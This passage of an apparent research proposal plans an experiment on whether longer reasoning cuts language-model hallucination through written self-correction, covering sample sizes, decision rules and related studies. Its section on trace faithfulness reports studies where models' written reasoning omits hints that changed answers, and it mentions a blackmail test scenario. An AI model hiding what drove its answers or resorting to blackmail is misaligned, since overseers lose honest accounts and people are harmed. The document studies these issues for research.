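Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points between two conditions, using the usual 5% significance level. Both conditions use the same questions, so they can subtract one result from the other for each question. If these differences have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the number of questions required is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{0.03^2}.$$

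With one answer per question in each condition, the difference is 1 if only the first answer is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. If exactly one of the two answers is right on a share $q$ of questions, then $\sigma^2 = q - 0.03^2$. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted a model to reconsider mathematics problems, exactly one of the two attempts was right in 23% of pairs. With $q = 0.23$, $\sigma^2 = 0.229$ and the experiment requires about 2,000 questions.

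Much of this variance comes from the random choice of tokens, and researchers can reduce it by sampling more answers. The rest comes from real differences between questions, because thinking helps with some more than others. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, then with $m$ answers per question in each condition

$$\sigma^2 = 0.15^2 + \frac{0.229-0.15^2}{m}.$$

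| Answers per question in each condition | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 560 |
| 20 | 290 |
| 100 | 210 |
| Unlimited | 200 |

The experiment would need at least about 200 questions, even with unlimited answers to each. Drawing 100 answers to each of 20 questions would also produce 2,000 answers per condition, but the standard error would be 3.5 points, which is larger than the effect.

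The correction effect needs a larger sample because it is the difference between two paired differences. If those vary independently, the variance doubles, and with 20 answers per question, each set would need about 570 questions. Rounding up to 600 in each of the three sets gives 1,800 questions. There are 12 groups, made up of six ordinary conditions and three kinds of resampling at two lengths each, so the experiment would need at least 432,000 responses. This is expensive but possible, since d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro analysed more than twice as many traces.

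The 15-point standard deviation is a guess, and a pilot study should estimate the real value. If it were 30 points, measuring even a single paired difference would require almost 800 questions, however many answers were collected for each.

### Which results would count

Researchers should decide how to interpret the results before they collect any data. The stored facts provide the main test.

The results would confirm the claim for this model if longer thinking clearly lowered the hallucination rate by at least three percentage points and beat the vote among independent attempts. Corrections would also have to account for at least half of the reduction, with a 95% confidence interval for the correction effect entirely above zero. Requiring half is a judgement about what "through self-correction" should mean. If the interval were above zero but corrections accounted for less than half of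 the reduction, they would be a contributing cause rather than the main one.

The claim would fail if longer thinking did not lower the hallucination rate. This holds even if the correction effect were positive, because the model might repair some answers while attempting more questions that it gets wrong. The claim would also fail if hallucination fell but the interval for the correction effect included zero and stayed below three points. An interval from −0.5 to 3.5 would be inconclusive because it includes zero but extends above three points. With 600 questions, the interval would extend about two points on each side of the estimate. If corrections had no effect, the experiment would have roughly a four-in-five chance of showing that any benefit was smaller than three points.

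If longer reasoning reduced hallucination through self-correction on derivations but not on stored facts, the claim would be true only where a model can check an answer by another method. The opposite result would be more surprising, because it would suggest that models are better at checking memories against one another than at redoing a calculation.

A confidence interval is more informative than a statement that a difference was not significant. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) compares answers to programming tasks generated from full and shortened traces, and finds that removing half of each trace made no significant difference to accuracy. Without an interval, readers can't tell from such a result whether the removed half did nothing or the study was too small to detect its effect. The paper pairs the results by task and adjusts for multiple tests. Researchers should make the same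 adjustment in this experiment if they treat more than one set of questions as a main test.

### Whether the written trace shows the real correction

A written correction may not reflect the computation that changed the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar problem in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, using questions with hints about the answer. Macar and colleagues explain that such hints can change a model's answers even when the reasoning trace never mentions them. Hints may also affect how often a model appears to reconsider. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

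In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the reasoning trace revealed it. In one trace, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the final answer hardly changed.

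Reconsiderations and similar moments appeared less than half as often in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout (0.020 per step) as in the others (0.045). Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments usually reflect real uncertainty. The difference is reasonable evidence that they are more than a habit of style, but it does not show that writing them changes the answer. The researchers also tested whether reconsiderations came shortly before or after changes in the probe's prediction, and the results varied by model and dataset.

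Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked three open models for an answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. The models usually settled on their final answer abruptly, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. The traces of gpt-oss-20b often continued to question and recheck the answer after that point. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in this later text, the final answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the earlier text. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because they also removed all the later text when they altered the earlier text. It still suggests that many late checks have little effect.

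The resampling procedure does not assume that a written check affects the final answer. If a check has no influence, as seemed true of some in Zhao and colleagues' tests of individual steps in mathematics, removing it should leave the final answers unchanged, so the check should add nothing to the correction effect.

Silent corrections are harder to detect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models openly fixed a planted error in 27% of continuations, and it separates these cases from those where the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that reasons in internal states instead of words settled on one answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases. Step 4 allows silent changes, so it would attribute any benefit from them to recall or computation. A correction effect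 of zero would therefore be evidence only against corrections that pass through written checks.

### Unnatural traces and labelling errors

Editing a trace can change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to correction. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of sentences the model generated itself. Step 4 therefore uses only the model's own sentences. But a sentence that appears only after 50 rejections is still unusual for the model. Redrawing ordinary sentences in step 5 partly controls for this, and researchers should also report whether the correction effect depends on the number of rejections.

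Another language model would have to label the checks, since there would be too many for people to read. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found good agreement between GPT-4o and human judges when labelling changes of strategy (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Kou and colleagues found that a model's labels reversed a trend that human labels showed. People should therefore label a random sample from every group without knowing which group it came from. If the labelling model missed a fifth of the checks, those checks would remain in the traces that should have none, and a true correction effect of 3 points might appear as about 2.4.

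### The closest published studies

Wolf and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of corrections inside natural traces. They estimated a small reasoning model's chance of reaching the right final answer from successive points in its traces on competition mathematics, then compared the chances before and after self-corrections. Most corrections changed the chance only slightly. Some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly. However, the comparison covered only traces that ended with the right answer. The chance had to rise by the end of such a trace, so the results can't show the average effect of a correction.

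Other studies already include many of the conditions, but none includes them all.

| Study | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Closed-book questions with thinking on and off, filler traces and recalled facts | Separate counts of abstentions, a vote with equal tokens, traces without checks |
| Zhao, Hooi and Ng | Closed-book questions with several thinking lengths, voting and abstentions | Filler traces, recalled facts, a vote with equal tokens, traces without checks |
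| Kang and colleagues | First and final answers within natural traces | Factual questions, continued thinking without checks |
| Wolf and colleagues | The chance of success before and after corrections | Factual questions, unsuccessful traces in that comparison, traces without checks |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Continuations with and without a given sentence | Factual questions, a way to stop removed checks from returning |
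| Macar and colleagues | A way to keep a removed idea out of the rest of the trace | Closed-book questions, a comparison of thinking lengths |

Combining two of these studies may be the quickest way to run the experiment. Gekhman and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen3-32B, on suitable factual questions, and Macar and colleagues have published their resampling code. Researchers would mainly need to label the checks, add a prompt that allows abstention, and test which facts the model has stored.
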